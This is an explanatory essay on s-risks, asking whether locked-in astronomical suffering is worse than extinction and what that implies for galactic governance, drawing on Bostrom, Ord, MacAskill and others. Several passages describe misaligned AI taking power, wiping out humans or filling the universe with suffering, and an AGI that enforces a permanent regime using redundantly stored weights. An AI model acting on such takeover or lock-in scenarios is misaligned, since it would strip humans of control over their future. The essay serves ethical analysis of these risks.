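# Locked-in astronomical suffering: whether it is worse than extinction, and whether long-term governance must rule it out

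## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Locked-in astronomical suffering is suffering that far exceeds all that has occurred on Earth so far and that nobody is able to end. It could occur in a far-future civilisation, most likely one that spans many star systems. Writers on the subject call the risk of an event that brings about suffering on this scale an s-risk. The subject belongs mostly to ethics and decision theory. People who work on it disagree about whether such a future would be worse than human extinction, and about what follows, if anything, for how humanity should govern itself if it ever settles other stars.

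Jordan Stone, a PhD student, posted the essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* to the online forum LessWrong in June 2025. He wrote that locking civilisation by accident into astronomical suffering "with no way out is literally the worst possible scenario". He concluded that a governance system for the galaxy, meaning whatever institutions, norms or machines would enforce rules across many star systems, must prevent it.

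Most of Stone's essay concerns a different danger, the few kinds of disaster that could spread through the whole galaxy, such as self-replicating weapons or a collapse of the physical vacuum that expands at the speed of light. He argues that settling the galaxy will not make humanity safe, because one of hundreds of millions of independent star systems will eventually set off such a disaster. Stone thinks the most likely reason for anyone to destroy a galaxy is to stop astronomical suffering already under way in it. He therefore includes preventing that suffering among his requirements for a governance system, and suggests a "back door" to extinction in case prevention fails.

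Stone therefore has two separate reasons for the requirement. One is that the suffering would be the worst thing that could happen. The other is that somebody might believe this and act on it, which would be dangerous even if they were mistaken. Stone states the ranking without arguing for it. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone (2026) has since put the probability that galaxy-ending disasters are real, and could destroy a galactic civilisation, at 20% to 70%, depending on the day. The ranking does not depend on that estimate, because a galaxy of suffering might be worse than an empty one even if nobody could cause such a disaster.

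The idea that extinction might be better than some futures was already present in Winston Churchill's essay *Fifty Years Hence* (1931). Most of the essay consists of forecasts, including nuclear power, lab-grown chicken meat, and workers bred under glass with no ambition beyond tending a machine. Churchill then imagined tyrants who could use such powers to control even what their subjects wished for, and asked whether a world in their hands should be wrecked. A collision with a wandering star, he wrote, "might be a merciful deliverance". Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, borrow the line to describe a long and miserable future for humanity. Churchill was writing about Earth, and the Soviet Union in particular, but his point about wishes also applies to a government on a galactic scale, because subjects who cannot want a different government are unlikely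 to overthrow the one they have.

### Why existential risk covers more than extinction

Much of the writing on the long-term future starts from the idea of existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as a risk of premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of civilisation's potential for a good future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of that potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These include a world without humans, one where civilisation has permanently collapsed, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

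An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the case of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. Humanity survives, but most of what would have made its extinction seem a loss is gone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, includes a case in which an artificial intelligence takes power, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves some humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Greaves also points out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, because successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling could take over whatever made humans matter.

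Existential risk is too coarse a category for the claim about suffering, though. Suppose a very good future has a value of 100 and an empty galaxy a value of 0. A drab permanent dictatorship might have a value of 2, and a galaxy of locked-in torment −100. All except the very good future are existential catastrophes, because each loses almost all of that future's value. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value", which fits the drab dictatorship much better than the torment.

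The coarseness also affects practical advice. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, a policy that replaces a 10% chance of extinction with a 10% chance of torment makes no difference.

Bostrom grants in a note that, on some theories of value, some states are much worse than nonexistence. He proposes calling that degree of severity "hellish" but chooses not to explore it. He also observes that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Stone's ranking, which concerns this unexplored part of the scale, is therefore consistent with Bostrom's framework.

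### Value, duty and chance

The minus sign in front of that 100 depends on where zero is set. Philosophers who compare whole futures usually begin with lifetime welfare, which is how well a life goes as a whole for the one who lives it. A life is worth living if its lifetime welfare is above the zero level, and not worth living if it is below. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for the value of an outcome that assigns 0 to every possible individual who does not exist in that outcome. This 0 means only that absent people add nothing to the total, not that they have a neutral experience.

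An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. The simplest axiology for whole populations is the total view, which says that the best outcome has the largest sum of lifetime welfare, counting everybody who ever lives. Suppose a future has three inhabitants, with lifetime welfare of +5, +5 and −4. The sum is 6, so on the total view this future is better than an empty one. If the third person's welfare is −12 instead, the sum is −2 and the empty future is better, even though two of the three people have good lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen also evaluates extinction under negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, and under views based on average welfare.

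Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with the value that an immediate, painless extinction would take away. A future is then worse than extinction when that value is negative, meaning that the extinction would leave things better than they would otherwise have been. Specifying that the extinction is painless separates the badness of dying from the badness or goodness of there being nobody left. Some of Stone's disasters might be nearly painless. A collapse of the vacuum, for example, would arrive at the speed of light, with no warning. Extinction by machines that hunt down inhabited planets would not be painless, and anyone who weighs up a real extinction has to add the suffering it causes.

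Ranking outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone should do. Total utilitarianism adds to the total view a theory of duty, on which the right act is the one that leads to the greatest sum of welfare. Many people accept some ranking of outcomes but reject that addition. A doctor can believe that a patient would be better off dead and still believe that killing him is forbidden. Bostrom lists similar considerations about humanity as a whole. If a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too, and the living may owe it to their ancestors to hand on what they inherited. Someone who ranks an empty galaxy above a tormented one can accept both points. The ranking gives them a reason to prevent torment, but they would need a further argument about duty to show that destroying the tormented civilisation is permissible.

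The remaining idea is expected value, which deals with uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, going without the government has an expected value of 99, and forming it has a value of 95. Under Maxipok, forming the government is still the better choice because it makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

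The result of the same sum can depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. Suppose that the 1% danger is a future of locked-in suffering. If that future has a value of −100, going without the government is still better, at 98 against 95. The government becomes the better option only if the suffering is worse than −400, that is, more than four times as bad as the good future is good. Someone who is sure that locked-in suffering is worse than extinction may therefore still think a 5% loss too much to accept for removing a 1% risk of it. To justify the loss, they would need some view about how much worse it is.

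### Three readings of "worse than extinction"

People who call astronomical suffering worse than extinction may have any of these claims in mind:

1. A future of almost nothing but suffering is worse than an empty one.
2. A mixed future, with many happy lives in it, is worse than an empty one if it holds enough extreme suffering.
3. A mere chance of such a future can make humanity's survival a bad gamble.

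The claim about almost pure suffering requires the fewest assumptions. If nearly every life falls far below the zero level, the total is negative, and there is no need to weigh joys carefully against pains. Stone's description of civilisation itself as being in a state of suffering fits this case best. A critic can still object that an empty galaxy is not better *for* anyone, because nobody is there, and so dispute the comparison with nothingness whatever the total.

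Mixed futures are harder to judge, and a galaxy of independent settlements (communities that each govern themselves in one star system) would very probably be mixed. Suppose 999 settlements have a value of +1 each and a single hellish one has a value of −100. The sum is 899, so on the total view this galaxy is well worth having. If the hellish settlement is at −1,000 instead, the sum is −1. A total utilitarian therefore agrees that suffering can make a mostly happy galaxy not worth having, but only if it outweighs the happiness. On a lexical threshold view, no amount of happiness in other lives can make up for suffering beyond a certain depth, and on a strict version one life with such suffering would be enough to make the galaxy not worth having.

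The mixture of happiness and suffering can also be an ordinary one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that if people really took in all the suffering of a given moment and acted on it, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". Williams was describing where an impartial concern for suffering would lead, and he meant the actual Earth, with all its happy lives.

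The claim about gambles is about risk, and people who agree on the value of every outcome can still disagree about it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use an example in which extinction is worth 0 and survival brings a 70% chance of a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of a dystopia worth −100. Survival has an expected value of 40, so it is better than extinction by that measure. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility, which can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. With the moderately cautious setting that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh choose, the 30% chance of dystopia gets a weight of 51%, and the value of survival drops to −2. On these figures, someone who maximizes expected value would accept any chance of dystopia below 50%, while the cautious person would stop at about 29%. Richard Pettigrew has used this kind of risk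 aversion to argue that people with broadly utilitarian values should work to make extinction more likely, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject that conclusion.

A person can consistently accept the claim about almost pure suffering and reject the other two. They would prefer an empty galaxy to one of unrelieved torment, but think that a galaxy with 999 happy settlements is worth having whatever happens in the last one, and that a 30% chance of dystopia is a risk worth taking. However, someone who thinks no possible future is worse than an empty one cannot accept the claim about gambles, because the gamble would then have no bad outcome.

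Wanting to avoid suffering and wanting to avoid risk can even support opposite conclusions. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that wanting to avoid great suffering is a reason to delay human extinction, because surviving humans might prevent suffering elsewhere in the cosmos, but that wanting to avoid great risks undermines this reason.

Stone's two proposals also rest on different claims. The claim about almost pure suffering can support a rule against letting the whole galaxy fall into torment, provided there is some real chance of that happening and the rule's drawbacks are worth accepting. If any happy settlements remained when somebody used the back door, its defenders would need the claim about mixed futures and would also have to justify killing the inhabitants of those settlements.

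## What counts as astronomical suffering

Everyone who writes about s-risks has an enormous amount of suffering in mind, but some compare it with all the suffering in Earth's past, some with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway, and others with the happiness that would exist alongside it. The choice of comparison matters a great deal in a galaxy of many settlements, because a single star system could contain far more suffering than Earth ever has and still be a tiny part of an otherwise good galaxy.

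### How the definition changed

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue for worrying about such suffering in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks. They credit the term "astronomical suffering" to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik. In an older abstract of their essay, they warned that settling space might produce "astronomical quantities of suffering". This is an absolute measure. The amount has to be very large, but the abstract gives no figure or standard of comparison.

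*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) counted a risk as an s-risk only if it involved severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel used almost the same words in a 2017 talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*. This definition sets the threshold by past suffering, which includes every war, famine and disease, plus several hundred million years of animals starving and eating one another. The threshold does not depend on forecasts. A civilisation that never left Earth and had only biological inhabitants would need a very long time to cross it.

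The suffering must also be "severe." An earlier wording of the Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page that volunteers edit, did not require intense suffering. A universe full of "mildly unhappy experiences" therefore counted as an s-risk, although the editors thought it very likely no worse than death. LessWrong's page of the same title requires intense suffering. Daniel suggested that the suffering would be roughly as severe as in factory farming, but on a far larger scale.

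Althaus and Gloor's essay, as last edited in August 2019, uses a different standard. It now defines an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. This is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, and it includes only suffering that we might affect. Anthony DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, explains the suffering we might affect as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

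The definition changed partly because the Earth-based version put people off. Under that version, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants still got occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, which seemed to imply that someone should prevent the whole utopia. The newer definition doesn't count the headaches as an s-risk, as long as there is a real chance of something much worse.

If a danger counts as an s-risk only when its suffering is significant relative to total expected suffering, whether it counts can depend on beliefs about other dangers. Suppose a tyranny would cause 1,000 units of suffering and has a 1% chance of happening, while spreading wildlife through space would cause 1,000,000 units but has a one-in-a-million chance. Expected suffering is 10 + 1 = 11 units. The tyranny would cause about ninety times that, so it is clearly significant. If new evidence raises the chance of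 spreading wildlife to 10%, expected suffering rises to 100,010 units, and the tyranny would cause only about 1% of that. It might no longer qualify as an s-risk, even though its probability and severity are the same as before.

Some people use the term more narrowly still. In a forum thread, *Question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks*, a researcher who has worked on reducing s-risks says they have no perfectly clear definition of an s-risk, but generally mean suffering that is astronomical in scale and large enough to make the value of the future negative. Factory farming of aliens would probably qualify if the aliens' suffering outweighed the good in everyone else's lives.

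### S-risk and existential risk

The LessWrong page uses four examples to distinguish suffering from extinction. Each involves a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| | Humans go extinct | Humans do not go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
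| **No astronomical suffering** | The AI wipes out humans | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but does not cause immense suffering |

All four are existential catastrophes. People most easily overlook the case of the simulated aliens. Other beings could still exist in the galaxy after human extinction, so anyone who prefers extinction to torment has to ask whether extinction would end the torment.

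No cell in the table fits an s-risk that is not an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only about 10^11 humans have ever lived, so the misery would far exceed that of all human history. But there would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, equivalent to less than one person on Earth today. Civilisation would still have achieved nearly everything it could. In a note, they concede only that the future would have been slightly better if the unhappy beings had been happy too.

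Daniel originally defined s-risks as the worst existential risks, those with the largest possible scope and severity. A passage updated in 2019 qualifies this. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thought the happiness outweighed the suffering might regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential. For that person, it would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

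A hyperexistential risk is a risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. The LessWrong editors suggest that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. That is plausible for a universe that contains only severe suffering. It is harder to accept for Althaus and Gloor's future, where the 10^25 suffering beings might well have a fate worse than death, but the future as a whole might be far better than extinction.

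### Where the suffering might come from

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by their causes, using a typology by the researcher Tobias Baumann. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of somebody pursuing another goal. An agential s-risk is one that somebody causes on purpose, and a natural s-risk arises without any agent.

In most scenarios about digital minds, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. An interstellar civilisation might force huge numbers of digital minds to do its computing, much as slaveholders used people for their labour without caring what it was like for them. It might also simulate the evolution of life elsewhere, perhaps to predict how alien civilisations would behave. If the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated animals might feel hunger and fear, and sparing them would make the results less accurate. Daniel adds that the first conscious AI systems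 might be unable to communicate in written language, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. Factory farming is a precedent. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. Few of those involved wanted the animals to suffer.

The suffering caused by spreading wildlife to other worlds would also be incidental. Settlers might seed planets with life because they value untouched nature. Unless they also protected the animals from predators, parasites and hunger, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. Animals may also exist on other planets already, and their suffering would be a natural s-risk that human extinction would not reduce. A spacefaring civilisation might be able to help them but decide not to, for the same reasons that people now mostly leave wild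 animals alone.

Under a tyranny, suffering may be the ruler's goal or something the ruler ignores. DiGiovanni cites evidence that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy hurting others may therefore be unusually good at gaining power, and if their rule were stable enough, they could go on doing so indefinitely. Even a dictator who isn't a sadist might believe, as many people do, that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and could use advanced technology to inflict such punishments on a vast scale.

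Cruelty can also be a means to something else. Daniel describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which Matt has to persuade Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's house. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He has nothing against her and only wants her to obey. The suffering of one digital copy is not an s-risk, but two powerful factions might use the same method on a larger scale. If only one of them cared about suffering, the other could extort it by threatening to create suffering.

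An AI system might even come to seek suffering by accident. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI that ends up with the wrong goal will usually be indifferent to it. But if an AI's makers have trained it to care about suffering, a small error could reverse that aim. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless case at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

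Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. That seems right about motives, since indifference is much more common than sadism. But deliberate suffering could still be worse, because someone who wanted suffering could make it far more intense than it would be as a by-product.

### Whether digital minds could suffer

Nobody knows whether a computer could suffer. People who think it possible usually argue that what matters about a brain is how it functions, and that a computer could function in the same way. Some support this by imagining that the parts of a conscious brain are replaced, a few at a time, with electronic parts that do the same jobs. The person would go on thinking and talking as before. If experience required living tissue, it would have to fade while the thinking carried on unchanged, which is hard to believe. Sceptics reply that experience may need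 a biological body, or that carrying out the right computation is not enough to produce it. They can accept that the electronic brain would behave just like the original and still deny that it would feel anything.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) contains the most detailed forecasts, from a survey in early 2025 of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They told participants to count only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for benefit and harm, so the answers bear on suffering as well as consciousness.

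The median participant put the probability that such minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that somebody will ever create one at 73%. The median probability that one will be created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants disagreed considerably. For 2040, the median was 50% among specialists in AI research and policy and 15% among professional forecasters, although there were only seven forecasters.

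Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median participant expected digital minds to match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and of a trillion within ten. One argument for such fast growth was that there may already be enough computing power for a trillion digital minds when the first one appears. A computer might need about 10^15 operations per second to match a human brain, so a trillion digital minds would need 10^27. A minority expected much slower growth. Even excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years.

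Participants disagreed about whether these lives would go well. They rated total digital welfare ten years after the creation of the first digital mind on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5, and 20% of those who answered expected a negative total. Optimists pointed out that designers could build minds to enjoy their work and that companies might find happy minds more productive. Pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and some worried that training itself might hurt them. Even if total welfare were positive, there could still be astronomical suffering. If 1% of a trillion digital minds were miserable, there would be ten billion miserable minds, more than the number of people now alive.

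Caviola and Saad acknowledge that people who think digital minds are likely or important were probably more willing to take part in their survey. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that in another survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, the median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%. That is broadly in line with Caviola and Saad's results, so their figures do not appear to result from an unusual sample.

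Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers found less support for AI consciousness in a 2026 survey that was mainly about consciousness in infants. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that when they asked which groups contain some conscious members, 39% of respondents selected future AI systems and 6% selected current ones. The survey had no option for undecided respondents, so someone who thought conscious AI was 40% likely would probably not have selected it. The two surveys may therefore conflict less than they seem to. A system might also be conscious without suffering, if none of its experiences were unpleasant.

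None of these forecasts rests on an agreed test for suffering in a computer, so they mainly show how seriously informed people take the possibility. If computers can suffer, the main effect is to increase the possible scale of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. At that density, all the unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example would fit around one star, and the happy ones around ten billion others.

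### When one star is enough

Ordinary animals are enough to cross the Earth-based threshold. Suppose settlers surround a star like the Sun with a swarm of habitats that collect its light. By one rough estimate, the swarm could support 10^20 people on conventional farming. Earth has about 10^10, so the swarm has room for about 10^10 Earths. Now suppose the settlers love nature and turn most of this space into wildlife reserves.

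The reserves would contain 10^10 times as much animal life as Earth. Earth has had animals for at most about 10^9 years. If animals in the reserves suffer as much as animals on Earth, a single year there would involve about ten times the suffering in the whole history of Earth's animals, even if the settlers themselves were kind and contented. After a thousand years it would be ten thousand times as much. The estimate of 10^10 may be too high, because Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which suggests room for two billion Earths rather than ten billion. The reserves would then take about six months, instead of about five weeks, to exceed the suffering in Earth's history.

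On the total view, a galaxy can contain such systems and still be a wonderful place. Suppose a galaxy has 10,000 hellish star systems with a value of −100 each, 10 million heavenly ones at +100 and 10 billion ordinary but good ones at +1. The total is about 11 billion, even though each hellish system is a separate instance of astronomical suffering. The hellish systems would cancel out the rest only if each were more than a million times as bad as an ordinary system is good. Keeping every system below the Earth-based threshold would be a bit like making sure that nobody on Earth ever got hurt.

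Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time suffers enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when counting everyone who will ever live. The galaxy with 10,000 hells meets only the first definition. Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians might accept either of the first two outcomes if it allowed greater happiness elsewhere or later, but would avoid the third under all circumstances.

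A comparison with extinction has to cover all the time that remains. The inhabitants of a galaxy might suffer terribly for a thousand years and then flourish for a billion, and extinction during those first thousand years would also prevent the flourishing. Stone's "worst possible scenario" must therefore last at least as long as the pan-generational outcome, which is why it matters so much whether anyone could ever end the suffering.

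Sotala and Gloor's test, however, still only counts how many lives are unhappy. If 51% of lives were slightly unhappy and 49% were blissful, most lives would be unhappy, but the total could be strongly positive. Conversely, a small minority in extreme agony could make the total negative even if most people were happy. On the total view, the severity of suffering also counts, so what matters is whether the suffering in the remaining future outweighs the happiness. On a lexical threshold view, much less suffering is needed, and a single hellish system might be enough.

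A future can have a negative total without being the worst possible outcome. A future worth −2 is worse than an empty one but nowhere near as bad as one worth −100. Stone's claim about the worst possible outcome would be literally true only if severe suffering filled almost the whole galaxy and lasted about as long as the galaxy could support it. A rule that forbade any settlement from crossing the Earth-based threshold would prohibit far more than that, so its defenders would need reasons beyond Stone's claim.

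## What would make a state of suffering irreversible

Every tyranny so far has been very short compared with the lifetime of a galaxy. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Writers who take the possibility of permanent suffering seriously argue that future technology could remove most of what brought such regimes down.

### Two meanings of "no way out"

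The most careful definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It calls a feature of humanity's long-term future locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still being unable to foresee things like the weather. Human extinction fits the definition, and so does global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

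The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he objects to the word "lock-in". It suggests a state that society cannot escape, whereas in some of the cases that matter most to him, people in power could change society but never do. It also suggests that things stay the same, but a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. And if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, that might affect the far future even if the American system of government later changed dramatically. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this effect if it could easily have gone otherwise, its consequences last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future will be. On this view, lock-in is a large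 amount of path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins.

Ord instead defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid defining it by what beings are able to change, because it is hard to say what options a being has if its makers designed it to dislike a certain change.

These definitions affect how to read Stone's phrase "no way out". Imagine two prison planets. On the first, machines run the prison, their makers are dead, and nobody left alive can switch them off. On the second, a ruler could free the prisoners with a single order but never will. Only the first literally has no way out. Stone probably had something like it in mind, since he wrote of civilisation locking itself in "inadvertently", which suggests people who regret what they have done and cannot undo it. But his ranking depends on the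 amount and duration of suffering, which could be the same on both planets. A governance system that prevented only the literal kind of lock-in would still allow the suffering on the second.

The broader meaning therefore suits Stone's purposes better, although it makes "no way out" a matter of degree. If a regime has a 1% chance of ending each century, it will last 10,000 years on average. To last a billion years on average, its chance of ending would have to be about one in ten million per century.

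### What ended earlier regimes, and what could remove it

States have fallen to foreign armies and to their own soldiers. They have also changed because their rulers died, or because new technology spread new ideas. An AI that enforced a constitution would mainly protect a regime from its own soldiers and officials. MacAskill sets out how this might work, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. He assumes that one power dominates the world and has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. To make its constitution permanent, this power would take four steps:

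1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police machine to obey the constitution. The machines also watch for anyone building machines with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
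4. It restarts the original AGI from time to time to check that the working versions, which change as they learn, still have the original goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A human court can drift from what the founders meant because it has only their words, but a court with access to their ghosts could ask them.

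Past tyrants needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and many of them fell when the army joined a coup or stood aside. A regime with automated forces would not have this weakness. But the training in the first step would have to work, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI a goal reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and if it were dominant it could ban all rival systems, which would let it use very slow and expensive methods to check its own. If the training failed anyway, they think the most likely result would be rule by AI systems with goals nobody intended, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

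Immortal rulers would remove the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to closely imitate his personality, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite, found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, so an immortal ruler would need the other mechanisms too.

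Designing its subjects would protect a regime against popular revolt. MacAskill thinks a dictator with advanced AI would be much more likely to rule people who approve of him than people who secretly hate him, because he would have had them designed to approve. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents or governments might be able to choose those of biological children as well. The regime would not need to watch subjects who it knew would never rebel. A democracy could also make its moral mistakes permanent by designing its children to share its values, if moral progress depends largely on new generations replacing old ones. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances this way, largely because older scientists die and younger ones think differently.

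Powerful people who modified their own minds to fix their beliefs would no longer have changes of heart. A religious zealot might make himself incapable of doubt, or a party member might prove her loyalty by making it permanent. Someone who modified himself to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep wanting this, would have no reason to undo the change. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Party members who had modified themselves could see the same thing and keep their faith. No argument could then make a ruler want to free his prisoners, which would make him a little more like the machines on the prison planet.

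New technology has often upset an old order without anyone intending it. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. A civilisation that had already made every important invention would have no more such surprises. It could also predict floods and diseases well enough that they would rarely threaten the government.

### Defence between the stars

A world government would have no foreign enemies. If humanity settles many stars under separate governments, distance might protect each from the others almost as well. In 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented an analysis of this question by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It concerns a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent.

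A laser gives no warning, but its light takes about 2.5 million years to cross between the galaxies, and the attacker has to aim using light that is already 2.5 million years old. The beam would destroy planets, whose orbits are predictable, but miss anything that had moved at random. A projectile could steer towards its target, but even at 90% of the speed of light it would give the defenders up to 250,000 years of warning, and they would only have to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, so whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

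The defenders' advantage shrinks over shorter distances. Between stars four light years apart, a projectile at 90% of the speed of light would give the defenders about five months of warning. Lasers could also hit settlements that stayed on planets or in a swarm around their star. MacAskill says only that permanent defence between star systems is plausible. Stone expects attackers to win in the long run, because there may be no defence against some weapons, such as a collapse of the vacuum.

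If MacAskill is right, a settlement whose rulers tortured the inhabitants could hold out forever against neighbours who wanted to free them. The neighbours could destroy the settlement if Stone is right, but this might not help the inhabitants, because a collapsing vacuum would kill them along with their rulers. A rescue would require weapons that could defeat the rulers and spare everyone else.

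### Whose suffering would last

All these mechanisms preserve power or values. They preserve suffering only if the values require or permit it, and a ruler who can design his subjects has little need to make them miserable. A permanent dictatorship could be fairly pleasant to live in, and very different from the future Stone fears.

However, beings could approve of a regime and still suffer under it. A designer could make workers who were in constant pain but too loyal to complain. A regime also needs approval only from those who could threaten it, so suffering could most easily become permanent among beings with no power.

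Animals are the clearest case. They cannot organise a revolt, and factory farming has grown enormously under both democracies and dictatorships. Even if its citizens were free and happy, a constitution that nobody could amend could make animal suffering last without any mention of animals. It would only have to protect the people who benefited from the farms or who liked their wildlife reserves as they were.

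Digital workers could be even more helpless, because their owners could copy, restart and delete them. Some might work for the governing institution itself, which might reset its AI systems often and test them in simulated emergencies to keep their goals from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare the most thorough tests to holding thousands of conversations with copies of one person, giving some of the copies drugs, putting others under great stress, and leaving others in strange environments for years. They warn that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They also think it may be possible to build AI systems that such treatment would not harm. An institution meant to prevent suffering would have to use AI systems of that kind, or it might cause some of the suffering itself.

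Prisoners' suffering could last because the rulers want it to. MacAskill, like DiGiovanni, worries that dictators are especially likely to be sadists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts more weight on belief, and counts fanatical ideologies as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. One of its authors argued in a reply to a reader that fanatics and malevolent people pose the worst risks because someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. A conqueror might also reconsider or accept a compromise.

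A fanatic can reflect at length on suffering and still approve of it. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus quotes several Christian theologians on the pleasure that the saved will take in watching the damned. Jonathan Edwards, a learned man who had thought hard about the subject, wrote that the sight of hell's torments "will exalt the happiness of the saints forever". A ruler who shared his view and had the power to build a hell would not see its permanence as a mistake.

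### Reasons to expect an end

MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He is answering the most natural objection, that nothing will last because nothing in history has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

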